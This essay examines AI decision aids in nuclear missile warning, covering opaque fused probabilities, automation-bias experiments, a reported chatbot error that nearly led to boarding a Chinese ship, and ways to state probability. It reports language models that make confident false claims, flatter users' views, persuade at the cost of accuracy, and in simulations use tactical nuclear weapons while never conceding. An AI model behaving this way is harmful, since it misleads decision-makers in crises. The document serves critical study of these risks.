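Suppose a fault makes one satellite report 20 missile launches that never happened. A second satellite watching the same missile field detects nothing, and it is too early for radar to detect any missiles. Two hypothetical warning centers receive this data. One has an older display of tracks, counts and sensor status. The other has a learned system that shows only a fused probability, a single figure that combines all the data.

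| | Older display | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| **What it shows** | 20 tracks from satellite A, none from satellite B, both satellites working | "Attack: 94%" |
| **What an officer can check in two minutes** | Whether the tracks move like missiles, and what satellite A's ground station sees | Whether the software is running, and what each sensor site sees |
| **Failures known in advance** | Sunlight on clouds, test data on a live line, a faulty chip | A missing data feed, or a weapon that was not in the training data |
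| **Is a second source independent?** | Satellite B is, if its data reach the officer without passing through the same faulty computer | Perhaps not, since the 94% may already include satellite B's data |

The officer with the older display can see at once that the warning depends on one satellite, and can use the two minutes to call its ground station. The officer with the machine-learning assessment can also call the sites, but does not know which one to doubt.

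The second officer would also struggle to interpret the answer. Suppose a site reports that satellite B has detected nothing, which should cut the odds of attack by a factor of 100. If the software has already taken satellite B into account, the chance of attack is still 94%. If it hasn't, the chance falls to about 14%. The officer cannot tell which figure is right without knowing whether the 94% already includes satellite B.

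The 94% also depends on how common attacks were in the training data. If developers trained the software on simulated cases, half of them attacks, the 94% would be correct only if half of real cases were also attacks. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, as in the earlier example of a crisis, the same evidence means about a 1.5% chance of attack. The older display avoids this problem because it gives no probability and leaves the people reading the screen to estimate the base rate themselves.

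### Why a learned system could be harder to question

Officers caught the false alarm of 3 June 1980 partly because the details looked wrong. According to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980*, a web page about government records on the incident, the screens showed two missiles, then none, then 200. A program that turned those counts into a single probability could have hidden the pattern that made officers suspicious.

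An alert's wording can also hide the evidence behind it. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagine an algorithm that detects signs of a missile being fueled. If the screen reads "fueling", an analyst may look for more evidence. If it reads "preparing to launch", the alert already includes an inference that may be wrong, since a crew might fuel a missile for other reasons.

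The lack of real attacks to train on is harder to fix than a badly designed screen. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports a debate in which Paul Scharre pointed out that nobody has training data for nuclear war. Developers could use simulated attacks, and DIU lists the ability to generate synthetic data as an advantage. But simulated attacks, like exercises, reflect what their designers expect an enemy to do. Software trained only on huge attacks might dismiss a warning of five missiles, as Petrov did, and the officer would not know why.

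Scharre also argued that AI is terrible at adapting to new situations and would be likely to fail in a nuclear crisis. This is out of date as a claim about all AI. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading systems had reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new ones every year. But it also describes performance as "jagged", with systems failing at some tasks that look easier, such as counting objects in an image. Though models have improved since the report came out in February 2026, their performance is still uneven, so an officer judging a warning cannot safely assume that a system that does well on hard cases will also do well on easy ones.

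Scharre's argument applies better to a narrow classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. If its only categories are "missile" and "not a missile", it has to put everything into one of them, including objects unlike any in its training data. It can also give such an object a high confidence score, because the score reflects how far the object lies from the boundary between the categories, which may have little to do with how closely the object resembles the training data.

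Northrop Grumman's software for reducing false missile tracks is a classifier of this kind. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force staff track more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. In a test on more than 100,000 tracks, machine learning removed 80% of the false ones without discarding a real one. That would leave about 240 false alarms per real event.

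The result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about missed missiles than about false alarms. If the test had the same mix of tracks as normal operations, only about 83 of the tracks were real missiles, and none of those can have been part of a nuclear attack. Even with all 83 detected, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence.

Crews can question the filter only if they can still see what it rejects. Sodders describes it as reducing the number of false events that operators see. But a manager at Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that the software would still show an operator a track that did not seem like a real missile, and leave the decision to the operator. Showing rejected tracks is much safer because crews can then disagree with the software's label, though it saves them less work.

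The manager also said that developers have to add new and modified weapons to the training data. Until they do, a new missile is an unfamiliar input, and an enemy planning a surprise attack might use a new missile for that reason.

A long record without mistakes would make all of these problems worse. Scharre warned that a system might work well in peacetime, lead people to stop thinking for themselves, and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. Crews may check any machine less as it becomes more reliable, whether or not it uses machine learning. But an older display still shows contrary evidence to an officer who trusts it too much, whereas the 94% figure includes nothing that might prompt doubt.

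There is already some concern about the use of AI assessments in conventional war. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on these assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. The strike is weak evidence that AI is harder to question than older methods, since bad intelligence can lead to the same mistake without AI.

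### Why it could be easier

The older systems were not very transparent either. Hartinger reported that four months of work had not settled the cause of the November 1979 alarm. The Department of Defense told President Carter that after the alarm of 3 June 1980, engineers had changed the computer program to recognize the same error if it recurred. A similar error occurred three days later, and the new code did not immediately identify it. In 1983, the Soviet computer gave its highest reliability grade to a false missile warning.

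American officers caught these faults without understanding the computer because they could get the sensor data in other ways. A warning center could keep that separate access after installing a machine-learning system, so whether it loses independent evidence depends more on how the center is designed than on machine learning itself.

A learned system could also give an officer a check that the older displays lacked, by recalculating the probability with one sensor left out, which might take less than a second. In the invented example, if the figure fell from 94% to 2% without satellite A, the officer would know that the warning depended on that satellite and whom to call. DIU asks for something similar, with "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance". Provenance means a record of where each piece of data came from. It is unclear whether any company can supply this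 in a form that a person can use in two minutes.

Software can also flag unfamiliar inputs, for example by measuring how far a new input lies from the nearest training examples and showing a warning if the distance is too great. This would help with a strange fault or a new type of test missile. It would help much less with the most important decision, whether a nuclear attack is real, because a real attack would also be unlike any real event in the training data. An officer who saw the warning would know to ignore the probability but would still not know whether the attack was real.

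Adding simulated attacks to the training data might stop the flag from appearing during a real one. But a fault that resembled a simulated attack would then look familiar too, much as the 1979 test data looked like an attack because engineers had designed them to.

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who debated Scharre, said that AI would give the president more time to decide by analyzing a missile's type and path faster. She is probably right about such tasks, because physics limits how a missile can move and crews have many real launches to test the software on. The time saved could go into checking whether the launch is an attack, which software is much less able to determine.

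### What explanations do

Experiments between 2020 and 2022 found that making the software explain its answer often fails to fix this problem. The experiments used simulated or fairly simple AI and paid online participants doing everyday tasks, so the conditions were very different from those in a warning center.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran studies in which 1,626 people either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score got 89%. People who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer, got 88%.

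The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. When the AI was wrong, adding explanations to the confidence score lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and the logic questions but raised it by about 5% on the book reviews. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews without help, which may be why the explanations did not mislead them there.

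Confidence scores were more useful. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, and seven were among the 25 reviews it was least confident about. But Bansal and colleagues first had to correct the scores using reviews whose right answers they already knew, and nobody can do the same for nuclear attacks.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before they accepted an answer. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The researchers called these methods cognitive forcing.

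| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people answer first, wait for the AI's advice, or click to see it reduced the harm from bad advice without lowering their overall score. But on questions the AI got wrong, they still did far worse than people with no AI, who got about half of them right. Answering first did not work significantly better than waiting or clicking, so many people who had formed their own view must have dropped it when they saw the AI's. A warning crew's first judgment may therefore not protect it from bad advice. People also tended to do worse on the questions the AI got wrong when they trusted it more and liked using it more, so a crew's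 own preferences may be a poor guide to which screen is safest.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, people may skip it and accept the answer, which could be why so many explanations fail to reduce overreliance.

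In one experiment, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, where solving the maze alone was hard but following a line was easy, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help on mazes of any size, because people had to trace them step by step.

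In a further test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. This has limited use for route-finding, since software that can detect its own route crossing a wall could choose another route. But in a warning center, a separate program could check the learned system's output against a few fixed rules. For example, it could turn the screen red if only one satellite supports a warning, or if radar should have detected the missiles by now and has not.

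People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This is encouraging, since a nuclear warning crew has a much stronger reason to be right. But a deadline makes checking harder, and a stronger incentive doesn't help an officer who has nothing to check. The mazes were also unusually easy to check because the explanations showed every mistake. A real machine-learning system's explanation may look sensible even when the answer is wrong, or may not describe what the software did.

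More recent results fit this account fairly well, although none settles the question for warning crews. In the Israeli targeting study of 2026, more detail about a target removed soldiers' reluctance to approve a strike on an AI's recommendation. This is consistent with Bansal's finding that explanations increase acceptance, but neither result shows that the extra acceptance was justified. The pathologists in the 2026 experiment relied on the AI slightly more under a ten-second countdown, as one would expect if people check less when checking is harder.

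### When an officer could still question it

Whether a learned system is harder to question depends first on what it has to judge. If it only has to decide whether an object is a missile, developers can train and test it on real launches, and crews can often find out afterwards whether it was right. Such a system could be as easy to question as an older display, provided that doubtful tracks stay on the screen. If it has to estimate the probability of a nuclear attack, it has no real attacks to learn from and nobody can properly test it. It would then be harder to question than an older display unless it met most of these conditions:

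- The screen shows which sensors support the assessment and which do not, in a form that an officer can take in at a glance.
- Officers can see or hear about the sensor data by a route that does not pass through the software.
- They can find out how the probability changes when the software leaves out a doubtful sensor.
- They know what share of the training cases were attacks, and what kinds of attack developers simulated.
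- The crew records its own judgment of the sensor data before seeing the probability.

Separate access to the sensor data is probably the most important, because it can expose failures that nobody predicted. The evidence for recording a judgment first is weaker, given how many people in the meal experiment seem to have abandoned theirs. Recording a judgment first also works only if the crew can still read the sensor data.

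Depp and Scharre also raise the possibility of requiring two AI systems with different algorithms and training data, by analogy with the rule requiring two types of sensor. This would guard against a programming error in one system or an enemy who has learned to fool it. It would protect much less against a faulty satellite that supplies data to both. The systems' developers might also simulate attacks in similar ways, because they would have the same few ideas about how a nuclear war might start, and both systems could then make the same mistake with equal confidence.

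The crew has three minutes for all of this. A 30-second delay like the one in the meal experiment would take a sixth of that time, though the crew could use it to look at the sensor data. In an attack from a submarine close to the coast, there may not be time for even one phone call after the probability appears. A commander who passes the probability on in that situation should tell the president that nobody has checked it.

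## Language-model briefings and persuasive confidence

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can give an officer a written briefing instead of a probability on a screen. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report written with a chatbot's help nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. According to the report, the ship was in the Middle East carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

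In this case, commanders believed a machine's false claim, and two nuclear powers could have clashed. There was no missile warning, though, and the officials probably had hours or days to check the report instead of minutes.

### How the doubt disappeared

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account step by step. The right-hand column below is partly inferred because the intelligence report is secret.

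| Step | What happened | What later readers probably could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Question | An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest | How the analyst had worded the question |
| Answer | The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo | Which source, if any, supported the answer |
| Write-up | The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report | That the central claim came from a chatbot |
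| Response | Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to board the ship | |

The AI's write-up probably did the most damage. Officers trust a standard intelligence report partly because they assume someone has checked its sources. The AI copied the format, but apparently nobody had checked the sources. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, also thinks the familiar format made a flawed analysis look like a conventional one.

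Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, though nobody has said publicly whether the analyst had contrary evidence or tried to check the answer. It fits the commanders less well, because they seem not to have known that AI was involved. They trusted the report as they would any other. Wariness of AI, which the Israeli soldiers showed in the targeting experiment, does not help people who do not know that AI produced what they are reading.

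Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their data. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and it did not explain exactly how officials discovered the error. It is also unclear whether the chatbot's first answer contained any doubt, which the analyst or the second use of AI would then have removed. If it contained none, a better report format would have had no doubt to preserve.

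The story rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, gave no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and look for others the public has not heard about. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

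The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military had no common guidelines for catching them. In this case a human check caught the error, but only just before the operation. As with the known false alarms of nuclear attack, we hear about the errors that somebody caught.

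A false intelligence report could also make a later missile warning more believable. If a rule like NORAD's old two-out-of-three test still applies, a chatbot's mistake about an enemy's intentions could count as positive strategic intelligence, and a single false sensor alarm would then be enough for a high-confidence report.

### Why a written answer is convincing

People often judge a writer's care by the quality of the writing. Suppose careful analysts hand in a polished report 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time (both figures are invented). A polished report then triples the odds that its author was careful. If both kinds of analyst have a chatbot write their reports, almost every report is polished, so polish is no longer evidence of care. Readers who keep judging by it will trust the careless reports too much.

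Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell from a model's words whether its answer is right. They had three models answer multiple-choice or trivia questions and explain their answers. They also recorded each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. The 301 participants read the question and the explanation, but not the model's internal confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

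Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The models' internal confidence figure distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than participants did, so the explanations did not convey useful information about the models' reliability that was available internally.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how confident they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so better phrasing can fix part of the problem.

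The experiment probably exaggerates how much people overrate models in everyday use. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant whose trust matched a model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are also several generations old. But most participants knew little about the subjects, so they are a fair stand-in for a president hearing a technical assessment, though not for a trained analyst.

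The effect of length would matter most early in the chain, among the officers who prepare the president's briefing. The briefing lasts perhaps 30 seconds, but the officers may have read several pages of fluent text and become overconfident. They could then pass that overconfidence on to the president, who would not see the text behind it.

A summary can also hide how many independent sources it rests on. Suppose a model is given a satellite detection, an intercepted message about missile crews, and a news story quoting an official who had read the intercept. It might write that satellite data, intercepts and press reports all point to an attack. Each part of that sentence is accurate, but there are only two independent sources, because the news story repeats the intercept. If each independent source multiplied the odds of attack by ten, a reader who counted three would multiply the odds by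 1,000 instead of 100. The KGB's RYaN project had a similar problem with its circular reports.

A model that linked each sentence to its source would make double counting easier to catch, but a crew with three minutes might not open the links.

### Models that agree with the user

Chatbots also tend to agree with what the user already thinks, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes a Princeton paper on the subject from February 2026. In that study, a popular chatbot's default replies had much the same effect as showing people only evidence that confirmed their view, making them more confident but bringing them no closer to the truth.

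Agreement from such a model is very weak evidence. Suppose it agrees with 90% of a user's correct hunches and 75% of the wrong ones (these figures are also invented). Its agreement should raise an officer's confidence in a hunch from 50% to only about 55%. An officer who mistook the model for an independent expert, who would endorse the same share of correct hunches but only 10% of wrong ones, would become 90% confident.

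This may have played a part in the ship case. An analyst who asks whether a cargo could include nuclear components may get a different answer from one who asks what the cargo is. Nobody has published the question used in that case, so we can't tell.

Washington Technology also reports on a January study from Wharton in which users of language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". If analysts behave the same way, telling them that a chatbot can be wrong will not be enough to prevent overreliance, just as it was not enough for Skitka's students.

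Defense One (2026) quotes a related warning that experienced analysts may stop using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions. That would be a real loss for an analyst who has read thousands of cargo manifests and often found out what was actually on board. It would matter less for an analyst judging whether an enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack, because intuition about that deserves little trust.

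### What the persuasion experiments measured

A chatbot can also answer objections, which a sensor display cannot. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated an issue online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning.

When GPT-4 had those personal details, it was more persuasive than humans in 64.4% of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive (95% confidence interval about 56% to 72%). The study also reports this result as an 81% increase in the odds of greater agreement after the debate, since a 64.4% chance is odds of about 1.81 to 1. Neither figure is the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed. Without the personal details, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

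In a far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people each talk to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. How developers had trained and instructed a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size or its use of personal details did. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more so. These are relative increases, so a model that had moved opinions by ten points would move them by about 15 after the most effective training.

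The larger study deserves more weight on personal details because it had about 85 times as many participants. It also found that the most persuasive models worked by packing the conversation with information, and that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. For briefings, this loss of accuracy is more worrying than the result on personal details.

If a briefing contains 20 factual claims and a crew has three minutes to check them, it has nine seconds for each. The crew might check two or three and assume that the rest are equally reliable.

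Neither study tested soldiers, imposed deadlines or asked a question whose right answer participants would soon learn. Political opinions may be easier to shift than a trained officer's reading of a radar track. The persuasion was also deliberate, whereas the developers of a briefing model would presumably want it to inform. But developers often train models partly on what users prefer. If officers preferred the briefings they found most convincing, that training could make a model more persuasive without anyone intending it.

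Persuasiveness can also prevent a mistake. Sankaran's proposed algorithm, which would argue that an alert is false, would be useless if nobody found its arguments convincing. But a model may be equally persuasive when it is wrong, and its persuasiveness would then not help an officer decide whether to believe it.

### What models recommend in a simulated crisis

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, studied how language models behave when they control nuclear weapons themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games against one another. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

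At least one model used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Full-scale strategic attacks were rare. No model ever gave in to its opponent, even when losing badly, though models sometimes reduced their level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

The 95% figure is the share of games that included nuclear use, not the share of decisions that favored it. Games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a constant 17% chance of nuclear use per turn would be enough to produce that figure. One aggressive model can also provoke another.

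These games are evidence about what models might recommend, but not about whether a leader would follow their advice, since no human took part. The models were also fighting an escalating war, and none had to judge whether a missile warning was real. They may have treated the exercise as a game to be won. Developers have since released newer models. People can be aggressive in simulations too, as in Weiner and Kütt's virtual-reality study, and Payne had no human players to compare the models with.

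The deadline result is the most relevant to nuclear warning, although it comes from one model. An officer might test a model in calm conditions, find its advice cautious, and then get quite different advice with eight minutes left. Testing the model under realistic deadlines would take few resources.

Tao's experiment tested whether people follow an AI's advice to strike, but Tao, rather than a model, wrote that advice. Nobody seems to have measured how often people follow a current model's own recommendations in a nuclear crisis.

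### When following a model is reasonable

Language models have become good at predicting world events. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

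An official who wants to know whether a ceasefire will last the month should therefore take a good AI forecast seriously. Rejecting it just because a machine produced it would be algorithm aversion, and would probably make the official's own forecasts worse. AI forecasts could also help with missile warning if they gave leaders a better idea of how dangerous a crisis was before any alarm sounded.

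The result does not apply to a lone analyst using a chatbot. Metaculus combined forecasts from ten of the best systems, and combining forecasts cancels some of their individual errors. The ship analyst appears to have relied on one chatbot's answer.

It carries over even less to the question of whether a nuclear attack has begun. Forecasters can learn from thousands of elections, ceasefires and price changes, but they have no past nuclear missile attacks to learn from. An attacker would also try to deceive the forecaster, which doesn't happen with most forecasting questions.

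Ordinary scoring also hardly penalizes a bad estimate of a very rare event. Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If one model puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 1 in 1,000 per day and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, their scores differ by about 0.1 points on a day with no attack. The professionals' lead over the AI team counted as a tie even though it was more than twice that difference.

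The same disagreement becomes much larger after an alarm. For an alarm from the hypothetical satellite system described earlier, the first model would put the chance of a real attack at about 50% and the second at about 1%. Two systems with nearly identical records could therefore give a president opposite advice.

Each day without an attack is slight evidence for the lower of the two estimates. About eight years without an attack would be strong evidence against a daily risk of 1 in 1,000. But a president most needs the estimate during a nuclear crisis, and there have not been eight years of crisis days to test it against.

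Militaries could still test models on related events that happen often enough to measure accuracy, such as missile tests, troop mobilizations and exercises that looked threatening. A model that mistook exercises for attacks would be unreliable in a crisis. Good results would justify some trust in a model's assessments of exercises, but slightly less in its ability to recognize an attack disguised as an exercise.

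## How to tell a leader how sure the machine is

If an officer tells the president that a warning is "94% certain", the figure could be the probability that an attack is under way, a judgment of how good the evidence is, or a record of how often the system has been right. These can differ widely. In the invented crisis example, the chance of attack after a satellite alarm is about 50%, and that estimate relies on a single sensor. Yet the system has been right on 99.9% of quiet days, and a president who hears only that figure may mistake it for the chance of attack.

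The quality of the evidence matters even when the probability is the same. In the invented peacetime example, the chance of attack is also about 50%, but only after radar has confirmed the satellite alarm. In the crisis, the radar result is not in yet, and its reading could raise the chance to 99% or cut it to about 1%, so waiting is well worth the time. In peacetime, the results from both sensors are already in, so waiting a few more minutes may change the estimate much less.

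Agahi warns that AI-generated assessments could influence decisions without accounting for important uncertainties. A briefing of perhaps 30 seconds makes this more likely, because the briefer can easily leave out doubts.

### Words for probability

Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), described how badly words can convey odds. In March 1951 he and other senior CIA analysts approved an estimate calling a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which surprised the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

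Kent and a colleague drew up a scale that tied five phrases to percentages. Others he worked with, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language a false precision, and he gave up on getting the scale printed in every estimate. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement on other terms.

US intelligence agencies now have an official scale for expressing likelihood. ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies, set it out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015).

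| Directive 203 | Range | Kent's nearest phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | – | – |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | – | – |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

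Both scales suit questions such as whether a country will invade its neighbor, but they work poorly for nuclear warning, where the differences that matter are often below 1% or above 99%. In the invented peacetime example, a satellite alarm raises the chance of attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. An analyst using the directive would probably write "almost no chance" both times, although the odds had risen about a thousandfold. At the other end, a president who requires 99.9% certainty before launching could not tell from "almost certain" whether the evidence was strong enough.

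### Likelihood and confidence

The directive separates confidence from how likely an event is. Confidence describes the basis for the judgment, including the quality and quantity of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

The rule has not ended the confusion, according to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers. The 2007 version of the directive required confidence levels without defining them, and agencies disagreed about what should determine them. Some considered only the sources, while others also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving a percentage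 for the probability and a letter for the quality of the sources, but dropped the experiment.

Likelihood and confidence are hard to separate completely. The National Intelligence University paper gives the example of analysts who say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, but that they have low confidence in this judgment. This makes no sense, because if the evidence is that poor, they should not be almost certain.

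Missile-warning officers use "confidence" more loosely. When NORAD reported high confidence because two kinds of sensor agreed, it combined the quality of the evidence with a conclusion about whether an attack was under way, and left out how likely an attack was before the warning.

The meaning of NORAD's reports shifted during the false alarms of June 1980. According to the Department of Defense memo to President Carter, NORAD reported on 3 June that the country was not under attack, because the radars and satellites had detected nothing. Three days later it reported "no confidence" in the displays. Taken literally, the second report meant only that the screens were wrong, which could also have been true during an attack. Officers understood it because they had seen the same fault that week, but a president new to the subject might not have understood it.

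The current wording for missile attacks is not public, but *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?* (DeGering, 2016) gives the wording for cyberattacks on the US military. The commander answers YES, CONCERN, NO or PENDING. The missile-warning instruction that Hayes analyzed mentions events "assessed as YES", so the missile scale may be similar.

These words are quick to say, and PENDING usefully separates "we do not know yet" from "no". CONCERN is much less useful because it means an attack "may be in progress or is imminent", which could describe a 2% chance or an 80% chance.

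### What the experiments measured

Several experiments have tested whether numbers are clearer than words. None involved a nuclear warning, and most measured whether people understood a statement, not whether they made a better decision.

*Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the directive's terms on 924 people online. People's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time when they had no guide to the terms, and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Readers who had to click or hover to see the ranges did not improve much. So a scale in an appendix, or in a manual the president has read once, will probably not help.

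Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities*, found that numbers alone worked as well as numbers with words, and that both worked better than words alone. In a short briefing, an officer could therefore give only the number.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence* (2023), the same researchers found that when people heard an analyst had higher confidence, they mostly changed their estimate of the probability, when they should mainly have narrowed the range of probabilities they thought plausible. Both intelligence analysts and members of the public made this mistake, though the study included only 41 analysts. If analysts confuse the two, a president under pressure will probably also hear "high confidence" as "very likely".

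Natural frequencies are another way to make probabilities clearer. An officer would say that out of 100 alarms like this one, about one is real, instead of giving a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined many experiments in which people had to work out such an answer with Bayes' rule. About 4% got it right when they saw percentages, and about 24% when they saw natural frequencies. Because three-quarters of people still got it wrong with natural frequencies, a crew should do the arithmetic before the call. The phrasing can also mislead in nuclear warning, because "one alarm in 100" sounds like a count of past attacks when it is a calculation from a guessed base rate.

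In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions with the chances stated in words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather more information, and both effects would be welcome after a missile alarm. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were less accurate. Numbers may therefore help the president, who receives the estimate, more than the crew, who produce it.

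Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) divided confidence into how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people could disagree, and how far new information could change the estimate. Each had a different effect on how professionals viewed a decision. This suggests that leaders can use specific statements about the evidence, although the study did not show that such statements improved decisions. Of the three, a president deciding whether to wait for radar would probably find it most useful to know how far new information could change the estimate.

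### When the machine expresses doubt

A machine's answers can include statements of uncertainty, which affect users' trust and sometimes their accuracy. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from what they believed was an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

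A machine's stated confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues found that people's self-confidence moved toward the AI's stated confidence and stayed there after the AI was gone. The effect was weaker when people learned immediately whether each decision was right. Warning crews can get that feedback on missile tests but not on attacks, so a system that always reported high confidence could make them surer than they should be.

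Pogrebna and Paul's 2026 account of a nuclear-crisis workshop is less rigorous. One participant said that "the AI gave us confidence", and another complained of not knowing what it was optimizing for. The workshop did not measure whether the bias warnings in its last round improved participants' choices.

### What calibration means, and why nobody can check it here

A percentage is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it roughly matches how often the event occurs. Suppose a program labels 200 tracks "90% likely to be a missile". If 180 of them turn out to be missiles, the program is well calibrated at that level. If only 120 do, the correct figure is 60%, and engineers can adjust the program.

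Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 5% of all tracks are missiles, a program that outputs "5%" for every track is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish missiles from anything else.

Engineers can check calibration for missile launches, because there are many of them, but not for nuclear attacks. If a system has reported a "94% chance of nuclear attack" five times and all five were false alarms, the 94% looks much too high. But nobody can find out what figure would have been right, because there has never been a true case. Simulated attacks can show only whether the system is calibrated for the simulation.

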